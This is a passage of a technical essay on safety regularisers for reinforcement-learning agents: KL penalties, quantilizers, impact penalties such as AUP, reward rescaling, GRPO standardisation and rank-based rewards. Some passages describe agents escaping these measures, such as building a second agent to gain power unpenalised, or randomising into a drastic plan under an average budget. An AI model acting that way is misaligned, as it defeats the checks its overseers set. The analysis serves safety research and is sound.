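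An agent's behaviour doesn't determine which set of reward errors its penalty allows for. With four actions, an entropy bonus, which rewards an agent for acting unpredictably, differs from a KL penalty against the uniform distribution only by a constant, so both produce the same policy. But their sets differ. If e is the error in an action's reward and β is the penalty coefficient, the KL penalty requires exp(e/β) to average at most 1 over the actions, while the entropy bonus requires the sum of exp(e/β) to be at most 1. If the proxy is perfect, every error is zero and the sum is 4, so the entropy bonus's set excludes a perfect proxy. Brekelmans and colleagues trace some puzzling conclusions in earlier work to this difference.

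Allowing for a larger set of reward errors doesn't always make the agent more cautious. *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts with the set of errors whose log-sum-exp, a smoothed version of the maximum, is at most ε, and derives from it a bonus for visiting a wide variety of states. Raising ε lowers the guarantee by the same amount for every policy, so the best policy stays the same.

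### Why plan for the worst error?

A researcher who has worked on alternatives to plain maximisation questioned the worst-case assumption in an online forum. The derivations assume an adversary who chooses the error after seeing the policy, but a real reward model already has its errors before the agent starts. The researcher could justify the assumption only loosely, by saying that optimising a proxy means optimising true value plus error, and a worst case is a simple way to model that. This didn't satisfy them, because always taking the action at the 99th percentile seems like it should be fine under slightly different assumptions.

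If the designer knew how true value and error were distributed, they could calculate the best percentile and have the agent always take the action at that percentile instead of randomising. The researcher's team was testing such cases and found that small mistakes about the distributions, particularly that of true value, can greatly change the answer. A designer who knows only roughly how large the errors are can't do this calculation but can still use a worst-case allowance.

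Another option is to weaken the adversary. One participant in a discussion of Taylor's earlier post suggested limiting the adversary to costs that a model could learn, so that developers could train it and the quantilizer together.

The simulations suggest that the full worst case is too cautious. In the four environments other than the chatbot, the best chi-squared coefficients on state-action occupancy were between 2% and 20% of σ. The theorem's formula gives coefficients that small only for correlations of about 0.98 or more. In the same four environments, Liu and colleagues got their best worst-case returns by assuming correlations between 0.3 and 0.9, for which the formula gives 44% to 95% of σ. Laidlaw and colleagues chose their coefficients using the true reward, which a designer normally can't do.

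## Whether an impact penalty can be rewritten as a divergence from a baseline

All the settings lie on one scale only if impact can be expressed as a divergence. Reading λ as an allowance for reward error doesn't show how to do this, because nearly any penalty can be read that way. A designer could try moving the impact penalty into the base distribution, using inaction as the base distribution, or comparing the futures that different actions lead to.

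### Moving the penalty into the base distribution

Suppose an agent pays for both divergence and impact, so that it maximises

E_P[U] − β × KL(P‖p0) − λ × E_P[c]

where c(a) is the impact of action a. Define a new base distribution in which high-impact actions are rarer:

p_c(a) = p0(a) × exp(−λc(a)/β) / Z_c, where Z_c = E_p0[exp(−λc/β)]

The logarithm of the agent's density ratio against this distribution is

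ln(P(a)/p_c(a)) = ln(P(a)/p0(a)) + λc(a)/β + ln Z_c

Averaging under P and multiplying by β gives

β × KL(P‖p_c) = β × KL(P‖p0) + λ × E_P[c] + β ln Z_c

The last term is the same for every policy, so the agent behaves exactly as if its only penalty were β per nat of divergence from p_c. One unit of impact corresponds to λ/β nats. This result is one case of a general formula that Dymetman proves for the difference between a policy's divergences from two distributions related by tilting.

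In the room with the vase, breaking the vase makes 5/11 of the states unreachable. With β = 1 and λ = 11, the penalty is 11 nats per unit of impact, or 5 nats for breaking the vase. If nine in ten people break it, the probability of breaking it falls from 90% to 5.7% in the new base distribution.

| Policy | KL from p0 | Impact charge | Total charge | KL from p_c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always breaks the vase | 0.105 | 5 | 5.105 | 2.862 |
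| Breaks it half the time | 0.511 | 2.5 | 3.011 | 0.767 |
| Always goes round | 2.303 | 0 | 2.303 | 0.059 |

The last two columns differ by −ln Z_c, about 2.24, in every row. If the short route saves 2 points of reward, the agent breaks the vase 31% of the time under either description, compared with 98.5% without an impact penalty.

This rewriting only works if the agent's objective already includes a KL penalty. The exchange rate grows without limit as β approaches 0 and is undefined at β = 0. The new base distribution also depends on β. Doubling β to 2 halves the exchange rate, and p_c then assigns a 42% probability to breaking the vase. A developer who adjusts β during training would therefore change the baseline as well as the weight on the KL penalty.

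The identity also applies to terms other than impact. The derivation of the tilted policy, also given in *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026), moves the entire reward into the distribution in the same way. Moving a term into the distribution therefore doesn't make it a divergence, because otherwise the proxy reward would be a divergence too.

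Changing the base distribution also weakens the guarantee about hidden harm. Actions with no impact are 9.4 times as likely under p_c as under p0, so a 1% quantilizer built on p_c could be 943 times as likely as people to take a rare action, instead of 100 times.

In a task with several steps, Z_c can vary between states, so the β ln Z_c term no longer drops out. In this room, the term is a penalty of 2.24 points for being in a place where people tend to break things. An agent penalized only for its divergence from p_c at each step would not receive that penalty, so it would have less reason to avoid such places.

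### Doing nothing as the base distribution

Impact penalties often compare the agent's actions with doing nothing, but a p0 that gives inaction a probability of 1 prevents the agent from acting at all. Every other action then has a base probability of zero, so any chance of acting makes both the density ratio and the KL infinite. No finite budget permits the agent to act, no positive β makes acting worthwhile, and a quantilizer does nothing at every q.

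Swapping the two distributions in the KL formula gives a finite but not useful divergence of −ln P(∅), where P(∅) is the agent's probability of doing nothing. An agent that does nothing half the time has a divergence of 0.69 nats, regardless of what it does the rest of the time.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, had the same problem comparing whole worlds. They wanted the world with an AI switched on to resemble the world in which a random fault had kept it off. The AI is on with probability 1 in the first world and 0 in the second, so the KL divergence between them is infinite. They suggested that some bounded divergence might work instead, but left the question open.

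For an AI that sends messages, they proposed a backup system that sends a random message if the AI is off, so that no message has zero probability. A designer could do the same for actions by giving each one a small base probability. If that probability is 1 in 10,000, always taking one particular action gives a divergence of 9.2 nats from the baseline. If it is 1 in 10 million, the divergence is 16.1 nats. The designer has to pick this probability arbitrarily, and stepping round the vase gets the same penalty as stepping on it.

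To make the penalty depend on an action's effects, the designer would have to give high-impact actions smaller base probabilities. Making each probability proportional to exp(−λc/β) would do this, but the designer would already need an impact measure c. The resulting distribution is the one the absorption identity gives when p0 is uniform.

### Comparing futures instead of actions

Armstrong and Levinstein's main proposal was to describe each possible world by billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. For each combination of values, the designer compares its probability with the AI on and with the AI off. The penalty is the largest difference:

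R = max over combinations of |P(combination | on) − P(combination | off)|

This is finite, but it can be much too small. With 30 independent facts, each equally likely to be true or false, every combination has a probability of about one in a billion. An AI could make half of the combinations impossible and double the probability of the rest, and R would be about one in a billion. Adding up the absolute differences avoids this problem. Half their sum is the total variation distance, which equals the largest change in the probability of any event and is 0.5 in this case.

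Total variation treats any two different combinations as equally far apart. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) uses a measure that counts a small movement for less than a large one. SafeLife is the Game of Life environment in which Turner and colleagues later tested AUP. Wainwright and Eckersley sampled 1,000 states from the future after the agent had acted and 1,000 from the future without its actions, and for each sample they mapped how often each square held each type of cell. The side-effect score is the earth mover's distance between the two maps, which is the least total movement needed to turn one into the other.

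Moving a cell counts for more the farther it goes, but never for more than 1, which is also what creating or destroying a cell counts for. A move of one square counts for 0.20, and a move of five squares counts for 0.76. If the cell's position were certain, the KL divergence between the two futures would be infinite in both cases, because each future gives zero probability to the other's state. *Look Back* (2026), which studies agents that learn counterfactual models of the world, uses the same distance under its other name, 1-Wasserstein distance. The paper uses it instead of Hellinger distance, a bounded divergence, because Hellinger distance compares the probabilities of next states and not how far apart those states are physically.

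Other proposals use the word "divergence" more loosely. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes impact as a divergence between features of the actual state and the same features of the baseline state. Its example is the expected value of the largest difference between matching features. This is an average distance between measurements, and it uses the features' probabilities only to compute the average.

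### Attainable utility as a set of test functions

Earth mover's distance belongs to a family called integral probability metrics. Each one compares two distributions P and Q by the averages of chosen functions, here called test functions:

distance(P, Q) = largest value of |E_P[f] − E_Q[f]| over all test functions f

*On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* (Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2009) lists several members of the family. Earth mover's distance uses all test functions that change by at most 1 per unit of distance, and total variation uses all functions with values between 0 and 1. Armstrong and Levinstein proposed a penalty of this type whose test functions are a large set of possible human utility functions.

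The AUP penalty has this form too, if its auxiliary rewards depend only on the state, as they do in Turner and colleagues' SafeLife experiments. The value of taking action a in state s is the current auxiliary reward plus the discounted value of what follows:

Qᵢ(s, a) = Rᵢ(s) + γ × E[Vᵢ(s′) | a]

Here s′ is the next state, γ is the discount per step and Vᵢ(s′) is the most auxiliary reward the agent could collect from there. Subtracting the value of doing nothing cancels the current reward:

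Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅) = γ × (E[Vᵢ(s′) | a] − E[Vᵢ(s′) | ∅])

Without the usual scaling, the penalty is λ times the average absolute value of these differences over N auxiliary rewards. It therefore compares the distribution of next states after the action with the distribution after inaction, using the auxiliary values as test functions.

AUP averages over its tests, whereas an integral probability metric takes the largest difference. The two match exactly if the test functions are all the averages of the N values in which each value has a plus or minus sign. The largest difference then comes from the signs that make every term positive, and it equals AUP's average.

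In the room with the vase, γ is 0.9. Stepping onto the vase lowers the next state's value from 10 to 0 for the intact-vase goal and from 9 to 8.1 for the bottom-left goal. The average discounted difference is 0.9 × (10 + 0.9)/2 = 4.905, which is half the total of 9.81 found earlier.

### What a small KL divergence guarantees

If the next states after an action and after inaction have nearly the same probabilities, no bounded test function can have very different averages. Pinsker's inequality makes this precise by stating that total variation is at most √(KL/2). If every auxiliary value lies in a range of width M, then

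penalty ≤ λ × γ × M × √(KL/2)

where KL is the divergence of the next state's distribution after the action from its distribution after inaction. With auxiliary rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the values lie between 0 and 10, so M is at most 10.

Suppose an action raises the chance that the vase falls from 1% to 2%. The KL divergence between the next states is 0.0039 nats, so the penalty is at most 0.40λ. If the intact-vase goal is the only auxiliary reward, the actual penalty is 0.9 × 10 × 0.01 = 0.09λ. The bound is loose, but a small KL divergence between next states still keeps the impact penalty small. *Divergence Inequalities with Applications in Ergodic Theory* (2024) shows how to derive similar inequalities for other divergences.

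The bound is no help when the results of actions are certain. Stepping down to go round the vase leads to a different square from standing still, so the KL divergence between the next-state distributions is infinite, although the unscaled penalty is only 0.45λ. The bound also doesn't turn a KL budget on actions into a limit on the AUP penalty. An agent that chooses actions with almost the same probabilities as people will have almost the same effects on average, but AUP compares each action with doing nothing.

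The converse of the bound is false, so limiting the AUP penalty does not limit KL, even when no outcome is certain. Suppose a coin on a shelf would show heads with probability 0.999 if the agent did nothing and tails with probability 0.999 if it nudged the shelf. The KL divergence between the two next-state distributions is 6.89 nats, but the AUP penalty for the nudge is zero if none of the auxiliary rewards depends on the coin.

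Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove that choosing better tests can't close this gap. KL, chi-squared and total variation are all f-divergences, which average a convex function of the density ratio over the baseline distribution. Apart from trivial cases, total variation is the only distance, up to a constant factor, that is both an f-divergence and an integral probability metric. To match it, AUP would have to test every bounded function of the state, which would give the coin as much weight as the vase.

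### When outcomes change names

An f-divergence depends only on how probable each outcome is under the two distributions, so renaming the outcomes doesn't change it. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) proves the same for continuous variables under any smooth, reversible change of variables. For instance, recording positions in feet instead of metres doesn't change KL, but it multiplies an ordinary earth mover's distance by 3.28.

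Suppose a lit match has a 1% chance of falling into dry grass if the agent does nothing and a 50% chance if it acts. The KL divergence from the do-nothing baseline is 1.61 nats. If a tap has the same chances of turning on and watering the grass, the KL divergence is also 1.61 nats, though only the match risks a fire. An impact penalty can distinguish the two actions if one of its test functions depends on whether the grass burns.

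The two kinds of measure also behave differently over time. To account for delayed effects, Krakovna and colleagues compare two simulations, one in which the agent does nothing after its action and one in which it never took the action. Both follow the same rules from then on, so by the data processing inequality, the KL divergence between them can never rise. If the match starts a fire that burns 1,000 trees, the KL is still at most 1.61 nats an hour later, but the expected number of burnt trees is 490 higher in the first simulation than in the second.

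TurnTrout (2019) argues in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* that an event can feel impactful only if something is physically different, but that not all physical differences are impactful. Physical distances can therefore misjudge impact as well. Naiff and Goel describe an AI that has slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will shift the orbits of the planets over a billion years. Killing everyone would be trivial in comparison if impact were measured by the mass displaced. An integral probability metric can reflect human priorities, but only if the designer puts them into the test functions.

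Attainable values also depend on what the agent itself can do. Naiff and Goel report that an agent penalised for gaining power can build a second agent and let that one gain power instead. The values the first agent can attain on the test functions stay the same, so the penalty doesn't capture the change.

Information-theoretic measures of influence don't distinguish harmful outcomes from harmless ones. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) mentions an earlier suggestion to penalise empowerment, which is the largest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and its future state. Mutual information is the KL divergence between the distribution of future states after each action and their overall distribution, averaged over actions. An agent with two buttons that reliably do different things has an empowerment of ln 2, or 0.69 nats, whether the buttons control a lamp or a missile.

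KL can track something that matters if the distributions are built from it. *IncentRL* (2026) converts an agent's distance from a target into the probabilities of a coin flip, then measures the coin's KL divergence from a fixed coin that lands on one side 99.9% of the time. The divergence rises from 2.76 nats at the target to 6.82 nats at a distance of 5. The paper acknowledges that this is a nonlinear distance penalty, and that writing it as a KL gives it no advantage over a simpler one. Writing a penalty for broken vases as a KL would likewise give it no advantage.

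A reader of *Reframing Impact* proposed measuring impact as the largest density ratio between plans. This makes impact a divergence by definition, but it measures selection among plans, not their results. The reader gives the example of an AI that removes the unprofitable half of people's stock-trading strategies, which would have an impact of only one bit but be "more than enough to get stupid rich".

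### Whether the agent should randomise

An agent penalised for the average impact of its actions has no reason to randomise. Choosing between two actions by coin toss gives the average of their penalised rewards, which can't exceed the higher of the two. The same holds over many steps. Brekelmans and colleagues write ordinary reward maximisation as a linear program over occupancy measures, and such a program always has a solution at a corner of the feasible region, where the policy is deterministic. AUP's penalty depends only on the current state and action, so subtracting it leaves an ordinary reward, and the same result applies.

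With a KL penalty, by contrast, the agent randomises because its best policy is tilted. The table shows how often the agent breaks the vase if doing so saves 2 points, with and without a KL penalty at β = 1. As before, nine in ten people break the vase.

| Impact weight λ | Impact penalty only | Impact and KL penalties |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 98.5% |
| 4 | 100% | 91.5% |
| 5 | 0% | 87.3% |
| 11 | 0% | 30.9% |
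| 22 | 0% | 0.3% |

With only an impact penalty, the agent switches abruptly from breaking the vase to saving it at λ = 4.4. Adding the KL penalty makes the change gradual, but it also pulls the agent towards what people do. At λ = 5, the agent with both penalties usually breaks the vase, which it would have saved with the impact penalty alone.

Randomising also matters for harms that the impact measure misses. An agent with only an impact penalty can put all its probability on an action that people take one time in a million, which gives a density ratio of a million. If that action has an unmeasured side effect, no bound like the quantilizer's applies.

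Some divergence penalties do have deterministic solutions, however. If the penalty is β per unit of total variation, the agent moves all the probability away from any action that scores more than β below the best one. When every other action scores that far below it, the agent always takes the best action.

Conversely, some impact penalties reward randomising. Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty compares the whole distribution of futures with the AI on and off. Suppose an election would be a fair coin toss without the AI, and the AI can't do its job without determining who wins. Always choosing the same candidate changes each result's probability by 0.5. Tossing a coin to choose the winner leaves both probabilities unchanged, so it avoids the penalty. The absorption identity doesn't apply to this penalty, because the impact of choosing one candidate depends on how often the AI chooses the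 other.

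## What happens to each setting when the reward is rescaled

Reward functions have no natural unit. An agent that only maximises its average reward will behave the same whether it is scored from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100, but an agent held near a baseline may not. A designer who reuses a setting with a new reward function therefore needs to know which changes to U leave the setting's effect the same.

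The table covers adding a constant to every score, multiplying every score by a positive number k, and applying a strictly increasing function f, which can change the gaps between scores but not their order. "Same" means the setting's old value still gives the same policy.

| Setting | U + constant | k × U | f(U) |
|---|---|---|---|
| q | same | same | same |
| n | same | same | same |
| B | same | same | policy usually changes |
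| β | same | multiply by k | usually no equivalent |
| η | same | multiply by k | new value, which depends on the scores |
| λ | same | multiply by k | sometimes no equivalent |

When the reward is rescaled, only the penalty coefficients need to be multiplied by the same factor, because their units include reward. This is what we should expect if every setting is an allowance for reward error, since doubling the reward also doubles every error in it.

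### Why each entry holds

**q and n.** A quantilizer and best-of-n use only the order of the scores, and none of the changes alters that order. Beirami and colleagues' exact formula shows this for best-of-n. If no two outputs have the same score, the probability of returning a given output is Fⁿ − Gⁿ, where F is the chance that a base draw scores no higher than that output and G is the chance that a base draw scores strictly lower.

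**B.** Adding a constant to the reward raises every policy's average by the same amount, and multiplying the reward by k multiplies every average by k, so the best policy within the budget stays the same. Other increasing functions can change which policy has the higher average. In the three-action example, squaring the rewards of 0, 1 and 2 gives 0, 1 and 4. With a budget of 0.92 nats, the agent then takes the best action 32% of the time instead of 26%, and the middle action 14% instead of 32%.

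With a penalty coefficient **β**, adding a constant to U leaves the policy unchanged, because it multiplies every factor exp(U/β) by the same number, which cancels when we divide by Z. Multiplying both U and β by k also leaves the policy unchanged, because U/β stays the same. If we replace U with f(U), a new coefficient β′ gives the old policy only if f(U)/β′ equals U/β plus a constant, so f has to be a straight line on the scores that occur. It always is when there are only two scores, as with a checker that marks answers right or wrong.

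**η.** The matching penalty coefficient is η = E_p0[(U − t)⁺]. Adding a constant to the reward shifts U and the cutoff t equally, so η stays the same. Multiplying the reward by k multiplies η by k. Under f, the agent still chooses among the same quantilizers, and setting η to E_p0[(f(U) − f(t))⁺] selects the original one.

**λ.** The agent ranks actions by U − λd, where d is the impact. Adding a constant to U doesn't change the ranking, and neither does multiplying both U and λ by a positive k. Applying other increasing functions to U can leave no λ that works. In the earlier example, a useful plan earned 11 with an impact of 1 and a harmful plan earned 100 with an impact of 10, so λ had to be between 9.9 and 11. If the rewards were squared, no λ would work, because it would have to be both above 1,098 and below 121. Taking square roots would widen the range to between 0.74 and 3.3.

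The column for constants assumes that the agent can't change how often it receives the constant. In the room with the vase, the agent loses 1 point per move and breaks the vase to save two moves. Adding 1 point per move makes the routes equally good, so any positive λ protects the vase. Adding 2 points per move gives the agent a net gain of 1 point for each move, so it maximizes its reward by wandering and never reaching its goal.

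### How large the effect can be

Doubling the rewards in the three-action example at β = 0.5 has the same effect as halving β to 0.25. The KL divergence rises from 0.92 to 3.67 nats, and the agent takes the rarest action 84% of the time instead of 26%.

The KL divergence in that example cannot exceed 4.61 nats, but it has no ceiling when the reward is normally distributed. In that case, the KL under tilting is σ²/(2β²), so multiplying the reward by 100 multiplies the KL by 10,000. If a developer changes a score from a fraction to a percentage and forgets to change β, a policy that was 0.01 nats from the base distribution would now be 100 nats from it. Best-of-n would need about 10⁴⁴ draws to reach the same KL. No real reward model stays normal that far out, but the KL penalty would no longer usefully restrain the policy.

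In *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) studied agents that earn a bonus for acting unpredictably, which is equivalent to a KL penalty against the uniform distribution. They noted that any change in the scale of the reward requires a matching change in the bonus's coefficient, and that a poor coefficient can drastically degrade performance. They therefore fixed a target for unpredictability and let the algorithm adjust the coefficient to meet it, which largely removed the need to tune the coefficient for each task.

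*A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* (Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues, 2020) applies the same idea to agents with several objectives. Instead of weighting the objectives, a designer gives each one its own KL budget, which limits how far that objective can move the policy from its current version at each update. In a test with three actions and two objectives, the researchers multiplied the rewards for one objective by 20. The agent with weights switched to the action with the highest reward for that objective, even when the objective's weight was only 0.1 and the other's was 0.9. The agent with budgets kept the same policies. In a harder task, a simulated humanoid had to run fast without using much energy. When the researchers multiplied the energy penalty by 10, agents with weights no longer ran well, but agents with budgets still did.

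A designer could treat impact as one of these objectives and replace λ with a KL budget, which wouldn't depend on the scale of the reward or the impact measure. But the budget would set only how strongly the impact measure influences the agent, so a designer who cares about broken vases still wouldn't know how many the agent will break.

### Rescaling the auxiliary rewards

A designer might rescale two kinds of reward in attainable utility preservation (AUP). *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) divides the penalty by the agent's auxiliary value for doing nothing, which, as shown earlier, cancels the scale of the auxiliary rewards.

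An added constant doesn't cancel, because it changes the divisor but not the differences that the penalty measures. In the room with the vase, where the discount is 0.9, adding 1 to both auxiliary rewards at every step adds 10 to every auxiliary value:

| | Original auxiliary rewards | After adding 1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| Intact-vase goal, doing nothing → stepping onto the vase | 10 → 1 (90% change) | 20 → 11 (45% change) |
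| Bottom-left goal, doing nothing → stepping onto the vase | 8.1 → 7.29 (10% change) | 18.1 → 17.29 (4.5% change) |
| Penalty | 0.5λ | 0.25λ |

Adding a constant doesn't change which behaviour best achieves the auxiliary goals, but λ would have to double to give the same protection. The version of AUP that Turner and colleagues tested in the Game of Life leaves out the division, so added constants have no effect on the penalty but scale does. If its auxiliary reward had been five times as large, a λ of 0.1 would have acted like a λ of 0.5, the setting at which the agent was more conservative.

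*Conservative Agency* also allows the designer to divide by the penalty for some mild action. This cancels both changes if the designer applies the same multiplier to all the auxiliary rewards. If stepping down is the mild action, its total change in auxiliary value is 0.9, and the total for stepping onto the vase is 9.81, or 10.9 times as much. Adding a constant changes neither figure. The designer then has to choose the mild action, as with Turner's paperclip.

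None of these divisions protects against rescaling the main reward. In most of the gridworlds in *Conservative Agency*, the agent received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal, which also ended the episode. Ending the episode reduced every auxiliary value to zero, a 100% change, so the net reward was 1 − λ and the agent never went to the goal when λ was above 1. If the reward had been 100, the agent would have gone there for any λ below 100. With the paper's default λ of 0.67, the largest penalty for ending the episode would have fallen from two-thirds of the reward to less than 1% of it.

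### Dividing by the standard deviation

A designer who wants to keep using a penalty coefficient can standardise the reward. Subtracting the reward's mean and dividing by its standard deviation removes the effect of any added constant or positive multiplier. If the reward is normally distributed, the penalty coefficient β and the KL budget B then satisfy β = 1/√(2B), so a β of 0.5 always corresponds to a budget of 2 nats.

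It is difficult to choose which rewards to standardise together. Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train its reasoning model R1-Zero, draws a group of answers to each question and standardises the rewards within the group. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) criticises this method because it gives questions different weights. If nearly all the answers to a question are right, or nearly all wrong, the standard deviation is small, and dividing by it makes the few exceptions count for more. Dividing all the rewards in a batch of questions by the same standard deviation would avoid this.

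For right-or-wrong marks, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the model's success rate. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, explain that with large groups, dividing by it changes what training maximises from p to 2 arcsin √p. Its slope is 1/√(p(1 − p)), which is 2 at a success rate of 50% and 4.6 at 5%. On a set of 215,608 mathematics problems, they calculate that extremely easy or hard problems supply 24.7% of the training signal with the division, compared with 13.9% without it.

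Dividing a question's reward by its standard deviation has the same effect on the trade-off as multiplying β by that standard deviation. A β of 0.1 acts like 0.05 on a question that the model gets right half the time, 0.022 at a success rate of 5%, and 0.010 at 1%. The penalty is therefore weakest, relative to the raw reward, on questions the model almost always or almost never gets right, and it changes as the model improves. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (Vojnovic and Yun, 2025) likewise finds that GRPO combines the reward with the base model in a fundamentally different way from ordinary tilting.

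Standardising discards more information about the size of reward gaps when groups are small. With two answers, the better one gets +1 and the worse one −1, whether their rewards differed by 0.01 or 10. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) examines a reward with a bonus for diverse answers, and calculates that standardising changes the final balance between answers by up to 0.19. Policies trained from a 9-billion-parameter model came within 0.01 of the calculated values.

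*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* proposes leaving out the division. Models trained with its version of GRPO reasoned about as well as those trained with standard GRPO, and their wrong answers were shorter. That version also dropped the division by answer length, and this change is the more likely cause of the shorter answers. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), a model with 1 billion parameters scored 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs without either division, against 52.6% in a standard run. That gap is about the size of the variation between runs, so the effect on accuracy may be small even though the effect on β is not small.

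### Replacing scores with ranks

Replacing scores with ranks removes the dependence on scale. *InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) replaces each score with a calibrated reward, the probability that the output beats a random draw from the base model, counting a tie as half a win. Applying any strictly increasing function to the scores leaves the calibrated reward unchanged. If there are no ties, the calibrated reward is uniform between 0 and 1 under the base distribution, so the KL divergence of the tilted policy depends only on β.

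The same fact fixes the largest density ratio. The average of exp(u/β) for a uniform u is β(exp(1/β) − 1), so the top-ranked output has a ratio of

exp(1/β) / [β(exp(1/β) − 1)] = 1 / [β(1 − exp(−1/β))]

which is very close to 1/β when β is small.

| β on ranks | KL (nats) | Largest density ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 1.6 |
| 0.1 | 1.30 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 3.61 | 100 |

A KL penalty on ranks with β = 0.01 therefore has the same bound on hidden harm as a 1% quantilizer, even if the raw proxy gives a disaster an enormous score. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) train language models on ranks and point out that this makes β comparable between domains. They describe the ideal result as approximately best-of-n with n = 1/β + 1, which is consistent with the exact match when the reward is the logarithm of the rank.

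A single β applied to raw scores isn't as consistent, even within one project. When Balashankar and colleagues scored 100 answers to each of 10 prompts, the relation between score and rank differed from prompt to prompt, so the same β could move the model much further on some prompts than on others.

Estimating ranks takes extra samples. Balashankar and colleagues drew 100 answers per prompt, and their error bound implies that every estimated rank is within 0.14 of the truth with 95% probability. Reducing that bound to 0.01 would take about 18,000 answers per prompt. Ranks are hardest to estimate at the top of the scale, because an output that beats all 100 samples gets a rank of 1 whether it belongs to the top 1% or the top 0.01%. Matrenok and colleagues needed only one to three reference answers per prompt for their best chat models. With one reference answer, the estimated rank is either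 0 or 1, which is right on average but very noisy for any single prompt.

Even a perfect rank discards how much better one action is than another. In the three-action example, the calibrated rewards are 0.45, 0.945 and 0.995. The best action's calibrated reward is only 0.05 higher than the middle one's, and the gap would be the same if the best action's raw reward were 2,000 instead of 2. Tilting on the calibrated rewards at β = 0.1, the agent takes the best action 15% of the time, with a KL of 1.97 nats. Tilting on the raw rewards to the same KL, it takes the best action 49% of the time, and the average reward rises from 1.09 to 1.28. The loss is worthwhile only if the designer doubts that the gaps between raw rewards are meaningful.

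An output's rank also depends only on how it compares with what the base model would have produced, so the best of a hundred bad answers ranks as highly as the best of a hundred good ones.

The lost information is often what matters for an impact penalty. Suppose one robot can break a vase to save a second, and another can break a vase to reach someone in a burning room. If breaking the vase is at the 99th percentile in both cases and going around it is at the median, both robots gain 0.49 in rescaled reward by breaking it. With a relative reachability penalty of 0.45λ, both robots are deterred once λ exceeds about 1.1, so no λ deters only the first.

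### Flattening only the high scores

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, keep some information about the gaps. Many reward models learn from pairs of answers, with scores fitted so that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another is σ(difference in scores), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) is the sigmoid function. Wang and colleagues call an answer good if a person would prefer it to some reference answer. They then ask for a policy that reweights the base model by the probability that each answer is good, raised to the power 1/β. Tilting does this if the reward is the logarithm of that probability:

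new reward = ln σ(U − U_ref)

where U_ref is the reference answer's score. Far below the reference, the new reward rises almost one for one with U. Above it, the new reward levels off towards 0.

Suppose people would prefer one answer to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. At β = 1, the raw scores multiply the probability of the second answer relative to the first by about 10, and the transformed scores multiply it by 1.01. At β = 0.1, the factors are about 10 billion and 1.09. A reward model can't reliably tell two such answers apart, so with the raw scores, a difference that is mostly noise would change behaviour enormously.

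In tests on helpfulness and harmlessness, the transformed reward gave higher win rates than the raw reward at the same KL. The transformation also limits the density ratio, which is how many times as likely an answer becomes after training. For helpfulness, Wang and colleagues set the reference at the 85th percentile of the base model's answers. At least 15% of base answers then have a probability of 0.5 or more of being good, so the normalizing constant Z is at least 0.15 × 0.5^(1/β). The density ratio cannot exceed 1/Z, which is at most about 13 at β = 1 and 6,800 at β = 0.1.

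The transform is more sensitive to the reward's units than plain tilting is. Preference data can't determine a constant added to all the scores for a prompt. Such a constant has no effect on plain tilting, but it would change the sigmoid's output, so the formula subtracts the reference score to cancel it. A designer also can't undo a change of scale by adjusting β, because doubling U changes where the transformed reward levels off. The method relies on the reward model's scores being accurate log-odds of human preference, and the designer also has to choose a reference answer.

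## Where a fixed penalty and a fixed budget come apart

Each KL budget that the agent uses in full has one matching penalty coefficient. The derivation of this match assumed a single reward function and an agent that can mix its options freely and always finds the best policy. When any of these assumptions fails, fixing the coefficient can lead to very different behaviour from fixing the budget.

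### A plan that no penalty selects

Suppose an agent can choose between three plans:

| Plan | Reward | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate | 4 | 3 |
| Drastic | 10 | 5 |

With an impact penalty, the agent picks the plan that maximizes reward − λ × impact. The moderate plan beats doing nothing only if λ is below 4/3, and it beats the drastic plan only if λ is above 3, so the agent never picks it at any λ. The agent carries out the drastic plan until λ reaches 2 and does nothing above that.

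Under a strict budget of 3, no plan may have an impact above 3, so the agent chooses the moderate plan. If the budget only limits average impact to 3, the agent does better by carrying out the drastic plan 60% of the time and doing nothing the rest of the time. This also has an average impact of 3, but it earns 6 on average, compared with 4 for the moderate plan.

As with KL, every λ gives an upper limit on what the agent can earn within the budget, in this case 3λ plus the best penalised score. The lowest of these limits is 6, at λ = 2. The agent can reach 6 under the average budget but only 4 under the strict one. The difference of 2 is a duality gap, the amount by which the lowest limit overstates what the agent can achieve under the strict budget.

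A penalty that rises faster than impact can close this gap. If the penalty is λ times the square of the impact, the agent picks the moderate plan when λ is between 0.375 and 0.444. That range is narrow, and a designer who could list the plans in enough detail to find it could choose the moderate plan directly.

Whether an average budget is acceptable depends on how harm grows with impact. If harm is proportional to impact, the 60% policy is no worse than the moderate plan, but if harm grows with the square of impact, it causes an average harm of 15, compared with 9 for the moderate plan. If the drastic plan does something irreversible, a designer would presumably not accept a 60% chance of it just because the average impact is within budget.

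### Why randomising closes the gap, and what it leaves open

The same issue arises for agents that act over many steps. The standard model of such an agent is a Markov decision process, in which each action earns a reward and affects the next state. A constrained Markov decision process adds other quantities, such as energy use or impact, and sets a threshold for the expected total of each.

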